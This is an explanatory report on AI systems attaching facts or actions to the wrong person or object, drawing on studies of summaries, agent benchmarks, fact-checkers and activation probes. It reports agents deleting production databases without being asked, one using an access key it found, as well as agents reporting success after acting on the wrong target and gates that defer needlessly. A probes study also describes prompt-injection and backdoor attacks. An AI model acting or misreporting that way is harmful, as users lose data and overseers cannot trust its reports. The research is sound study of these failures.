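Accounts of Microsoft's next step differ. Nieman Lab reported in September 2024 that Microsoft had added an automatic reply that explained the error and cleared Bernklau. Magnussen and Böhme write that a filter prevented Copilot from using his name at all. Both could be right if Microsoft changed its approach. A filter stops the accusations, but it also hides a journalist's work from readers and possible employers. With either measure, the model could still mistake another court reporter for a defendant, and that reporter would have to complain separately.

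### When a summary leaves out the distinguishing detail

Shortening a text can also create a misbinding. Magnussen and Böhme give the example of a biography in which "Senator Grundy" served in the United States Senate from 1929 to 1930 and "again" from 1829 to 1838. Joseph R. Grundy served the later term and Felix Grundy the earlier one. Keeping only the title and surname merged the two men. The dates reveal the mistake here, but they may not when members of one family lived through similar events in the same year.

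Such mix-ups matter in asylum interviews, where applicants often have to describe what happened to their relatives as well as to themselves. Suppose a woman tells an official that soldiers arrested her sister in March and came for the woman herself in June, after she had fled. An AI assistant then writes in its summary that soldiers arrested the woman in March. If she later says she was never arrested, the official may conclude that she has changed her story.

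Britain's Home Office uses a GPT-4o tool to summarise asylum interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer, for the officials who decide the claims. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing critical of the tool, reports that the Home Office fully rolled it out in April 2026.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials of an AI summary tool in 2024. Technical specialists checked every summary before officials could use it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or had missing information. The evaluation doesn't break these failures down, so it's unclear whether any of them attached an event to the wrong person. It also doesn't give the number of summaries the 9% is based on, although officials using the tool logged 334 cases.

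The Home Office found no sign that the tool made decisions better or worse. But the officials in the trials never saw the summaries that specialists had rejected, so this result applies only to summaries that had passed a check. Alsherif and Deen write that caseworkers now don't have to compare a summary with the transcript. If nobody else checks them either, the trials are a poor guide to how the tool affects decisions today.

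Officials who used the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. The Home Office stresses that the summary is an aid and doesn't replace any step of the process, and none of the officials it interviewed thought a summary had influenced their decisions. This is somewhat reassuring, but officials might not know if they had absorbed a wrong fact from a summary. They also spent less time reading the transcript, where they could have found the mistake.

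The trial's summaries were harder to check because they didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers left this out to keep the trial technically simple. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law website, the tool creates new text instead of indexing the existing record. This matters for identity errors because an index would direct the official to the applicant's own sentence about her sister, where the fact is still attached to the right person.

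In the example, the applicant is best placed to notice the error because she knows whom the soldiers arrested. But Alsherif and Deen write that applicants don't learn that the Home Office has used AI in their case, and can't see or correct the summaries.

### How often does it happen?

Most published error rates are not enough to answer this question, because they combine misbinding with other errors or measure something else. The table compares five results, including three from studies described earlier.

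| Setting | What the figure counts | Result | Separate rate for misbinding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City council transcripts (Martin and Venugopal) | 960 speakers named by both the model and research assistants | 125 completely different names, of which 86% occurred elsewhere in the transcript | About 11%, as a rough estimate |
| Meeting assistants (Khairy and colleagues) | Failures | Over 60% belonged to the three most common types, including misattributed speech | Not in this figure |
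| Summaries of patient records | 147 sets of comments from ten physicians | Reports of inaccuracy mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucination | Not in this comparison |
| Asylum interviews (Home Office) | Summaries | 9% inaccurate or incomplete | No |
| AI Overviews (Oumi, cited by The Decoder) | Answers | 91% correct | No |

The council study comes closest to measuring the rate of wrong-person errors. Assuming the research assistants made no mistakes, about 108 of the 960 names (11%) seem to have belonged to somebody else in the same transcript. But this figure is not a good estimate for meeting summaries in general, because the model had to work out who was speaking, which can be harder than summarising a transcript that already includes the speakers' names.

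The figure for meeting assistants is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how often an assistant fails. The physicians' comments include only what they noticed and chose to mention, so they leave out any case where a doctor didn't notice that a diagnosis belonged to another patient.

The same underlying accuracy can also produce very different error rates per name and per summary. If a summary names ten speakers and has an independent 11% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of at least one wrong name is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. Conversely, if an asylum summary contains 40 statements, each with the same independent chance of being wrong, an error in about one statement in 420 is enough to produce a failure rate of 9% per summary. Real errors tend to cluster, for example when two speakers have similar names, so these conversions are rough, but they show why the 11% per name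 and the 9% per summary should not be compared.

The risk can also be well above the average for a few people or companies. Google's overviews may be right about nearly every publisher but repeatedly wrong about one whose name resembles a notorious company's. According to the publishers, the accusations against Verlagshaus24 appeared in searches on three dates within three weeks.

Collections of known cases don't fill the gap. Magnussen and Böhme searched several databases of AI incidents and found very few documented errors about individuals, many of them known because somebody had complained. People are more likely to complain about a false conviction than a false award, and they can't complain about a summary they never see. Magnussen and Böhme plan a benchmark for errors about people, which could count identity and role errors separately. To measure the risk to a company like Verlagshaus24,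 such a test would need pairs of easily confused entities.

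## What happens when an AI agent acts on the wrong target?

People who read Google's summary of Verlagshaus24 could check it before acting on it. An *agent*, an AI system that acts through software tools, may act on a mistaken identity before anyone can check. It can email the wrong person, cancel the wrong order or delete the wrong database, and then report that it has finished the job.

### From a name to an identifier

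To carry out the earlier request to "email Alex about the launch", the agent chooses a tool that sends email, but the tool needs an address, not a name. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tried to email two people by name, got an error message, and then had to look them up in the contacts. The agent in our example also searches the contacts for Alex, picks one of the records it finds, and puts that person's address into a *tool call*, a structured command to the email program. The program uses only the address, so it can't detect that this is the wrong Alex.

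The mistake can happen because the request fits more than one Alex, the search misses the right one, or the agent chooses badly from a complete list. After its error, the agent in that study wrote itself a rule for choosing between matching contacts. It would prefer an exact name, the same city or the most recent contact, and would ask the user if the choice was still ambiguous. But there is nearly always a most recent contact, so an agent following this rule might rarely ask.

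An agent can copy an identifier correctly and still be wrong about what it refers to, such as when it mistakes a live database for a test copy. Many requests also contain several references. To email Alex about the launch, the agent may have to find the right person, email thread and document, and a mistake about any one of them makes the action wrong.

### The right tool on the wrong entity

A request to reschedule the launch meeting can lead to four outcomes.

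| | Right entity | Wrong entity |
|---|---|---|
| **Right tool** | Moves the launch meeting | Moves a different meeting |
| **Wrong tool** | Cancels the launch meeting | Cancels a different meeting |

Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested how often agents move the wrong meeting. They wrote 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. Five models (two from Amazon's Nova family, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) did every task under each of six methods, for 300 runs per method.

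Four of the methods required the model to act. In the simplest, the model received the request, the records and the tools, and had to produce a tool call. The models never used the wrong tool under any method, but under the simplest one they acted on the wrong entity in 26% of runs. Hiding irrelevant tools lowered this only to between 24% and 25.7%, which makes sense because the models were already choosing the right tool. Giving the model a list of candidate entities made no difference.

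The errors came from a few kinds of task. The table shows how often two of the methods acted on the wrong entity.

| What made the target unclear | Simplest method | Only relevant tools shown |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Several people or things with similar names | 20% | 20% |
| Several versions of a document | 0% | 0% |
| A date, or which of several events the user meant | 100% | 90% |
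| Several related customer accounts | 0% | 0% |
| Nearly identical records | 0% | 0% |
| One name used in several systems | 20% | 20% |
| Request and records left several possible targets | 100% | 92% |

The percentages imply that eight tasks depended on a date or event and that five had no single right answer. These 13 tasks produced 65 of the simplest method's 78 errors. Without them, its error rate would have been about 6%, so the actual rate of 26% depends mostly on how many hard tasks the researchers wrote. The researchers describe their results as diagnostic, not as estimates of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

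Five tasks had no single right answer, and the study counted any action on them as an error. These methods required the model to act, so the 100% failure rate was largely a result of the study's design. The date and event tasks had an official answer, but all five models got it wrong every time under the simplest method. They typically moved an internal "launch sync" instead of the intended launch event. The models may share a weakness, or the requests may not have identified the event as clearly as the researchers thought.

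### A gate before the action

The other two methods add a check between choosing a tool and using it. Each tool has a list of entities that the agent must identify first. An email needs a recipient, for example, while a thread and an attachment are optional. The agent searches for every plausible candidate and scores each one from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the request. It may act only if the best score is above a threshold *τ* and exceeds the second-best by more than a margin *δ*.

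Suppose the minimum score *τ* is 0.8 and the minimum lead *δ* is 0.1. If Alex Chen scores 0.90 and Alex Kumar 0.85, the agent has to stop, because the lead is only 0.05. It also has to stop if they score 0.60 and 0.20, because even the better match is weak. A tracker that is similarly unsure can assign labels provisionally and correct them later, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent, so it first asks whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success.

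The agent also records the evidence for each choice, such as a job title or a recent email thread. The stricter version of the gate doesn't let it act without this evidence. In the experiment, the researchers implemented the gate by prompting the models to compare candidates, so the scores were the models' own uncalibrated judgements.

| Method | Completed the task correctly | Acted on the wrong entity | Completed it correctly, or deferred when there was no single right answer |
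|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest method | 74.0% | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Gate | 31.7% | 0% | 40.0% |
| Gate with required evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 34.3% |

Both gates prevented every wrong-entity action, as would an agent that never acted. The first gate deferred in 205 of its 300 runs, and only 25 of those involved a task with no single right answer. In at least 127 of the 205, the simplest method had acted correctly, so more than half of the deferrals delayed a task that would have gone well. Suresh Babu and Indukuri nevertheless report an over-clarification rate of zero, because they counted only questions about tasks they had labelled unambiguous.

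The experiment ended when the agent deferred, so it may overstate how many tasks deferring would leave unfinished. A real user might answer in a few seconds, and the agent could then finish the task. Seen this way, the gate prevented 78 wrong actions by having the agent ask 205 questions. That is worthwhile if the agent is deleting customer accounts, but not if it is only opening documents.

The user's answer can also be wrong. *Finbot* (2026) tested a payment assistant on simulated bank customers, a quarter of whom confidently misremembered one detail of the payment they were asking about. In one variant, customers who rejected a shortlist could choose from the full list. This helped more of them find the right payment but also raised the share who confirmed the wrong one, to 3.1% in one condition and 4.9% in another.

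### When the search hides the second match

A gate can compare only the candidates that a search returns. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied what agents could see. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but there are two reservations under that name. The table shows how often agents carried out the requested action, averaged over 16 tasks of this kind. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

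| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with a count of two matches | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models did much better when anything in the search result pointed to a second record. If the result gave a count of two, they always looked up the other record and then didn't act. But when the result gave no sign of the second record, they acted almost as often as when only one existed. Zhao and colleagues prove that better models alone can't solve this problem. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether one record matches or two, it must act equally often in both cases until it asks a question.

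They then tested the problem in tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. In 87 online-shop tasks, they gave each customer a double with the same name and zip code. The shop's search tool returned only the first match. When it returned the double, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account or used its payment method in 262 of 1,131 conversations, or 23%. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 Sol in 7 of 40. When the real customer came first, the earlier agents never touched the wrong account, but only because of the order of the shop's records.

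The researchers tried several remedies. Having the search return both customers reduced changes to the wrong account to about 5%, but in 39% of conversations the agent revealed the other customer's private data. Adding a warning to the search result, and an instruction not to treat a name and zip code as proof of identity, stopped the two newest models from changing any account, including the wrong one. Even when the customer had no double, the number of tasks they completed fell from 67 of 80 to 2 of 80.

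The best solution was to change the search tool so that, when two customers matched, it withheld both records until the agent supplied a street address that matched one of them. A truthful customer who knew the address could then never reach the wrong account, and agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was no second matching customer. This worked better than a general instruction to be careful because the tool's response specified which question to ask. Anyone else who knows the address could pass the check, so a real shop would still need a login.

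Search tools that hide a second match seem to be rare. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 418 lookup tools and found only four that clearly returned just the first of several matching records, three of them in benchmarks. Many others cut off long lists without warning, but nearly all show at least ten records, enough to include both customers in this test. The 23% therefore applies only after an unusual coincidence and doesn't measure how often a shop's agent changes the wrong account overall.

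### "I rescheduled the launch meeting"

An agent that has moved the wrong meeting may report, "I rescheduled the launch meeting." It would write the same sentence if it had moved the right one, because it takes the phrase "the launch meeting" from the user's request, not from the calendar entry. The calendar program doesn't expose the mistake either, because it received a valid command and reports success.

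In one tau-bench conversation, an agent told a customer, "I found your account, Yara," and then cancelled another Yara's order. The earlier agents changed the wrong account in 262 conversations, and in 211 of them no one had questioned in an earlier message whether it was the right account.

The records show whether an agent acted on the right target. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) compares copies of a simulated workplace's records from before and after each task. If an agent moves the wrong meeting, the comparison shows that an expected change is missing and that an unrequested one was made. Either is enough to fail the task. This works in a test because the researchers have specified the correct result in advance. An ordinary user would have to examine the changes and recognise that the wrong meeting had been moved.

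An agent can get the right result even when it ties evidence to the wrong entity. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge, C2. If it checks charge C1, finds that the amount is right and refunds C2, the customer gets the right amount. But the agent has used evidence about one charge to justify refunding another, and next time the amounts may differ. The benchmark counts such a run as a failure. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, judged 98% of proposed actions correctly when it only had to allow, block or defer them. When it had to gather the evidence and carry out a single action itself, it succeeded in 60% of cases. The failures include incomplete checks of every kind, so they don't show how often misbinding occurred.

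### Two deleted databases

On 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev ended up deleting the database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, while using Claude Code to set up a website. The best account is his own, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, published under the name alexeyondata. He managed the site with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases. Terraform records what it manages in a *state file*, which Grigorev had left on an old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing system as missing and began building a second one.

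Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. The agent reported that it had identified them and was deleting them. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new computer so the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, which listed the real platform. It then said it would use `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created the duplicates. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue.

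The command deleted the database, the network and the servers of the real platform, along with the automatic backups.

`terraform destroy` deletes whatever the state file lists, so replacing the file changed what the same command would delete. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to the set-up mistake on the new laptop. That mistake created the duplicates, but the command hit the real system because the state file was later replaced. Amazon, which hosted the platform, restored the database 24 hours later, including a table with 1,943,200 rows of course answers. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too heavily on the agent, and now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself.

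The second case, from April 2026, is less clear-cut. An agent working for the company PocketOS deleted a *volume*, a unit of storage, that held the company's live database. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The agent had found an access key on the user's computer and sent a delete command that identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. The command didn't show whether the volume belonged to the live system or to *staging*, a separate copy for testing.

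Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* quotes the agent's explanation to the company's founder, Jer Crane. According to that explanation, the agent had assumed that it was deleting a staging volume and that the deletion would affect only staging. If so, it mistook the target, but a model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause. The agent also chose the wrong action, since nobody had asked it to delete anything.

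Railway recovered the data and changed its system so that users can undo such deletions for 48 hours. This gives people time to correct an action on the wrong entity, if someone notices it. Zhao and colleagues found a possible drawback when they gave 13 earlier agents an action they could undo. Agents that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve agents acted when the search had counted a second matching record, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in at most half of those runs.

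## How can a wrong binding be detected?

An agent that moves the wrong meeting may report success in the same words it would use if it had moved the right one. To catch the error, a checker has to examine the link between the fact and the entity. Most automatic fact-checkers split a text into short claims and seek evidence for each one separately, which can leave that link unchecked.

### Why checking facts one at a time fails

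*FActScore* (2023) is the best-known checker of this kind. One language model splits a text into *atomic facts*, short sentences that each contain one piece of information. Another checks each fact against Wikipedia, and the score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. This method assumes that a paragraph is true if all its sentences are true, which the merged biography of Dick Hanley disproves. Here are six claims from that biography.

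| Claim about Dick Hanley | Supported by the swimmer's page | Supported by the football coach's page |
|---|---|---|
| Born on 19 February 1936 | Yes | No |
| American | Yes | Yes |
| Competition swimmer | Yes | No |
| Attended the University of Michigan | Yes | No |
| Died on 16 December 1970 | No | Yes |
| Died at Stanford University Hospital | No | Yes |

Every claim has a "yes" somewhere in its row, so the paragraph scores 100%. *D-FActScore*, which Chiang and Lee introduced in 2024, first groups the claims that a reader with no prior knowledge would take to be about one person, which here means all six. It then checks the group against only the page that fits it best, the swimmer's. Four of the six claims pass, for a score of 67%. The full paragraph gets the same two scores.

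Human annotators scored 300 biographies both ways. ChatGPT's score fell from 98.3% to 92.1%, Tulu's from 91.9% to 83.2%, and Llama 2 13B's from 94.8% to 78.4%. Llama had looked more accurate than Tulu because it copied sentences from the pages it retrieved, so each copied sentence had support. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did, but Llama's score dropped by only 8.9 points, compared with 16.4 under human scoring.

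D-FActScore can't detect a complete swap between namesakes because it selects the reference page based on the claims in the answer. If someone asks about a swimmer and gets an entirely accurate biography of a coach with the same name, every claim fits the coach's page and the score is 100%. The metric can detect an answer that merges the two people, because some of the claims won't fit the selected page.

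The same weakness affects errors that have nothing to do with identity. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) rearranged true events from stories so that they implied false causes. They measured checkers by *AUROC*, the probability that a checker scores a randomly chosen good text above a randomly chosen bad one. A perfect checker would get 1. FActScore got 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Their own checker did better by also comparing the order of events, but comparing order would not help in the Dick Hanley case.

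### What came after D-FActScore

No single successor has become standard. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) still describes splitting a text into claims and verifying them as the dominant approach. Some later methods, including Molecular Facts and DnDScore, try to specify who or what each claim is about before checking it. For example, "He died in 1970" might become "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970", which the page about the coach Dick Hanley doesn't support.

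Rewriting the claims can introduce new errors. *Enoki* (2026) tested a program that replaced pronouns with names before checking. This improved detection by about 3 points on one dataset but slightly worsened it on two others, where the program sometimes chose the wrong name and so created a new misbinding. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, instructing the model to reject a sentence such as "They later moved to Berlin" if readers would disagree about who "they" are.

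Detection is simpler when the evaluator knows in advance which entity the text should describe. *It's All Training* (2026) asked models about 500 subjects with Wikipedia articles and checked each claim only against the article on that subject. This check would catch both the merged Hanley biography and a complete biography of the wrong Hanley. The method works for a test with a prepared list, but a user who asks about "Dick Hanley" may not know that there are two.

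Searching the sources for contradictions as well as support only partly solves the problem. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) scores each claim by subtracting its strongest contradiction in any passage from its strongest support in any passage. If the sources include both Hanleys, one page strongly supports "died in 1970" and the other strongly contradicts it, so the claim should score about zero. But "born in 1936", which belongs in a biography of the swimmer, should also score about zero. The scores would indicate that something is wrong, but not which claims belong together.

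General-purpose detectors catch some misattributions. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) contains 6,461 machine-written texts in which people marked the unsupported passages. GPT-5-mini flagged 75% of those passages at least in part. Another model sorted the 2,524 misses and judged that 64% were mistakes by the human annotators and 7% were misattributions. Excluding the annotators' mistakes, misattributions make up about a fifth of the remaining misses. Only the misses were sorted, so the share of misattributions that the detector catches is unknown.

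Developers can also train detectors on examples of wrong bindings. *InFi-Check* (2026) creates such examples by taking two related sentences and assigning the actions or attributes in both to one subject.

### Four checks that need only the text and its sources

An overseer who can't see inside a model can still check its report against the records. The table lists what four such checks can catch.

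| | Tracing by identifier | Testing constraints | Comparing independent reports | Reordering the entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Swap** | Yes | Only if the result is impossible | Unless both reports share the error | If order caused it |
| **Merger** | Yes | Only if the facts conflict | Unless both reports share the error | If order caused it |
| **Stale binding** | If the record is current | If dates conflict | If one report uses a newer source | No |
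| **Reused identifier** | If another identifier is unique | If dates conflict | If one report uses another identifier | No |
| **Evidence from another entity** | If the evidence has its own identifier | Rarely | If both reports cite their evidence | If order caused it |

**Tracing by identifier.** Suppose an assistant has to support every claim about a server with the server's serial number and the number of a relevant record. It writes that the server Elm has a backup from last night, gives Elm's serial number and cites backup record 771. A program opens the record, finds the serial number of another server, Ash, and rejects the claim. The program also has to check Elm's serial number against the company's inventory. Otherwise, the assistant could give Ash's number as Elm's, and the program would accept the claim because the number matches the backup record.

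Wrong bindings are harder to detect with names than with serial numbers. In the council transcripts that Martin and Venugopal studied, checking whether a name appeared in the transcript would have missed most of the wrong speakers, because their names occurred elsewhere in it. Comparing the model's names with those the research assistants recorded also raises false alarms. About 260 names differed, and in 85 of those cases the research assistant had written down only a surname.

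A language model used to match names can add errors by mistaking a name for a famous person's. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) gave models names that were similar but not identical to those of public figures. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took the altered name for the public figure in 66% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 79% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 95%. Some names can't be resolved at all. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), an agent checking matched names mostly gave no verdict on names shared by several people or places, because the information provided didn't show which one was meant.

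It is also safer to have an ordinary program, rather than a model, make the final comparison between claim and record, because a program comparing two serial numbers has no prior knowledge that could affect the result. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct answers in a marking key with wrong ones and had models mark answers against the altered key. One key listed Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, so a model following it should have accepted "Bing Russell". Models often relied on what they already knew instead, and their marking accuracy fell by as much as 48 percentage points.

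Tracing can't show which Alex a user meant. The check that runs before an action is meant to catch that ambiguity. Tracing would also have missed Copilot's error about Martin Bernklau unless the records listed reporters and defendants in separate fields.

**Testing constraints.** A wrong binding can sometimes be detected because it produces an impossible combination of facts. If a summary has Ana chairing a meeting in Leeds at ten o'clock and signing a contract in Oslo at half past, it has probably merged two people called Ana. If an order to delete Elm is older than the machine now called Elm, someone has probably reused the name. The test misses errors that produce a plausible combination, such as the merged biography in which Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970.

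Constraints are least effective at detecting swaps. Suppose the administrator knows that exactly one of Ash and Elm is due for deletion. This rule excludes the two of the four possible reports that give both servers the same status, but it leaves both the correct report and the swapped one. The rule does help in the earlier example of a model that answered separately about each server, where rejecting the impossible reports raises the share of correct ones from 64% to 94%. But a model that avoids repeating a status when it writes the summary would already satisfy the rule, so the rule would not detect any of its errors.

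Comparing reports from two assistants can reveal a wrong binding if their errors are independent. If each assistant independently swaps Ash and Elm in 5% of reports, they disagree 9.5% of the time and are both wrong only 0.25% of the time. If both misread the same badly worded log entry, they can make the same swap in the same 5% of reports and never disagree. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. In Suresh Babu and Indukuri's experiment, models from three companies all chose the wrong event in the same tasks.

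Asking one model several times gives even weaker evidence. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can confidently repeat a systematic error. In its example, a model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart, given that the musician recorded for Warner Bros. and was not associated with the All-Stars. Both men recorded for Warner Bros., but Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model chose Clapton, perhaps because it had learned a stronger link between him and the label.

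Tong and colleagues remove the keyword that most affects the model's choice and have the model answer again. If its first answer was wrong, the model often switches to the right one, but if its first answer was right, it more often becomes uncertain. On questions about scientists where the model knew the relevant facts, this method detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.91. The method is promising for catching errors that asking the same question repeatedly would miss, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

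A program or a person should compare the reports, since models are poor at pointing out disagreement. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) put two conflicting answers into texts of about 1,000 words. Models nearly always gave one answer and didn't mention the other. The prompt asked for only a name, but models still didn't mention most conflicts in the settings where the researchers removed that instruction.

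**Reordering the entities.** Language models partly use the order of mention to link facts to entities, so an overseer can put Elm's records before Ash's and ask again. If the two servers' statuses are swapped in the new answer, at least one of the answers is wrong. In experiments on binding, position was least precise in the middle of a list. With 20 servers, moving the first ten to the end brings the middle servers to the two ends of the list. Each server's own entries should stay in their original order, since otherwise an old status may appear to be the latest.

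Changing the names tests for a different cause of error, the influence of the names themselves. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) replaced the characters' names in 508 questions about scenes with insincere politeness, leaving the dialogue and relationships intact. Average scores fell by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points for four of the five models. The names therefore affected the answers, but the study didn't measure whether a changed answer reliably indicates a misbinding. An answer that passes both tests can still be wrong if the records are unclear or out of date.

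### Reading the links inside a model

A checker with access to a model's activations can compare the model's answer with the links the model formed while reading. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt did this with Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2, in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2025). Their texts described two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist," their method should recover two *propositions*, WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

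The method reads bindings from the model's activations in two steps. First, it applies four small probes to each token's activation, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. The occupation probe might find "nurse" at one token, "physicist" at another and nothing elsewhere. Then the method calculates how strongly each occupation is bound to each name and chooses the strongest match. To use made-up figures, if "nurse" scores 0.9 with Greg and 0.2 with Laura, the method concludes that Greg is the nurse.

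The difficult part is to measure binding without also measuring meaning, since "nurse" may resemble "Laura" for other reasons. Feng and colleagues began with two people and two countries and moved each pair of binding tags to its midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated which small changes to a name and a country together would bring back the right answer. The 50 most important directions, out of 5,120, were enough to carry the binding. For activations *s* and *t*, the binding score is

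score(*s*, *t*) = Σₖ *σ*ₖ² (*s* · *u*ₖ)(*t* · *u*ₖ)

where *u*ₖ is one of the 50 directions and *σ*ₖ its importance. The score is high when the two activations point the same way along the important directions.

Feng and colleagues built the probes from simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. The next table compares the probes with the model's answers to direct questions. Each score is the number of correctly recovered facts divided by the number of distinct facts across the correct and recovered lists. For example, if the correct list has six facts and the recovered list has five of them plus one wrong fact, the score is 5/7, or 0.71.

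| Text | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Story | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template with prompt injection | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Story with prompt injection | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish story with prompt injection | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish story with backdoor | 0.00 | 0.68 |

A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker hides in the text a model reads. The injected instruction "Always answer the opposite" ruined the model's answers but left the probes almost unaffected. A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only in certain conditions. The researchers trained the model to answer wrongly when the text was in Spanish, and the probes still recovered most of the facts.

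In ordinary conditions, asking the model worked better than using the probes. The model got all six facts right in 93% of the English stories, compared with 55% for the probes. The probes are useful when something corrupts the answer after the model has read the text correctly.

The texts stated the sex of two people in stereotypically male or female jobs, and the model was more accurate when the facts fitted the stereotype. The probes showed much less of this gender bias but still some, so part of it had probably affected how the model linked facts to people. A probe reads those links, so it can't correct an error that the model made while forming them.

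The method is still far from ready to monitor a company's servers. Its vocabulary covered only 60 names, 16 countries, 14 occupations and 41 foods. When a text mentioned three people, the binding score didn't clearly separate the second from the third. The score also partly followed the order of mention, as the model seems to.

### When the model has the right link but gives the wrong answer

The attacks showed that a model can hold the right link and still give a wrong answer when someone causes it to. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) measured how often this happens without an attack, in 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each trial paired eight entities with eight tasks, added 64 random tokens as a distraction and asked for one entity's task. The pairs were random, so prior knowledge couldn't help.

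Each model went through 600 trials three times. One third of the trials served to train a probe, another third to choose which layer it reads, and the rest to test it. A *legible failure* is a wrong answer for which the probe can still find the right task in the model's activations.

When a model gave the wrong task, the probe found the right one about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight tasks. The difference was 19.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.1 to 29.6. The average covers 14 models, because the other two made too few mistakes to measure. The probe's accuracy ranged from 8%, worse than guessing, to 65% across individual models.

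The probe might have been detecting the last task in the list, or whichever task stood out. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list the same and asked about each of the eight entities in turn. The probe's output changed with the question, and its accuracy across the questions was 0.371 above chance.

An overseer doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong, so the researchers combined the probe's prediction and the model's answer into a *signed disagreement score*. Suppose the probe predicts "delete" as Elm's task with a confidence of 0.9. The score is +0.9 if the model also answers "delete" and −0.9 if it answers "keep". The negative score is a strong warning that the answer is wrong. Without the sign, the probe's confidence was no better at detecting wrong answers than the model's own confidence, because the probe's confidence in the right task can be high even when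 the model gives the wrong one.

The signed score's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence (interval 0.036 to 0.126), which means it was about eight percentage points more likely to rank a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Its AUROC was also 0.065 higher than that of a measure of how often 16 sampled answers agreed.

The comparison with *predictive entropy* was inconclusive. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and it requires no probe. The signed score did better by 0.025, but the interval ran from −0.025 to 0.078, so entropy may be just as good on average. For anyone who can see the model's output probabilities, entropy is probably worth trying first. However, it is weak at detecting errors the model makes confidently, and on some models the signed score did much better, including by 0.19 on Pythia 2.8B.

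### Repairing answers, and spoiling them

Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried to correct the answers. When the probe and the model disagreed, they pushed the model's activation away from the pattern typical of the model's answer and towards the pattern typical of the probe's, without knowing the correct answer. They tested this on eight models, with six pairs per trial and a longer distraction.

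Accuracy rose on all eight models, by an average of 0.168 (interval 0.066 to 0.280). A push of the same size in a random direction corrected far fewer errors, so the direction mattered. But the repair also made 3% to 36% of the previously correct answers wrong. The table shows the results for three models per 100 questions. Its two middle columns are estimates from rounded rates.

| Model | Right before | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Right after |
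|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 32.3 | 2 | 45 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.0 | 12 | 21 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 89.0 | 5 | 6 | 89.7 |

For the most accurate model, the repair spoiled almost as many answers as it corrected. The probe and this model disagreed on about 12 questions in 100, and the model had been right on roughly half of them. Flagging these disagreements for a person to check would be a better use of the probe, since a false alarm would take some time to review but leave the right answer in place.

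### What the probes can't yet do

The questions in *Legible Failures* had one-word answers and came from artificial lists. Ravulapalli and colleagues make no claim about real documents. The next case they propose testing is an agent that reads a symbol in a program and then edits the wrong thing. The study also provides little evidence about the best models, because the two most accurate made too few errors for the main measurement.

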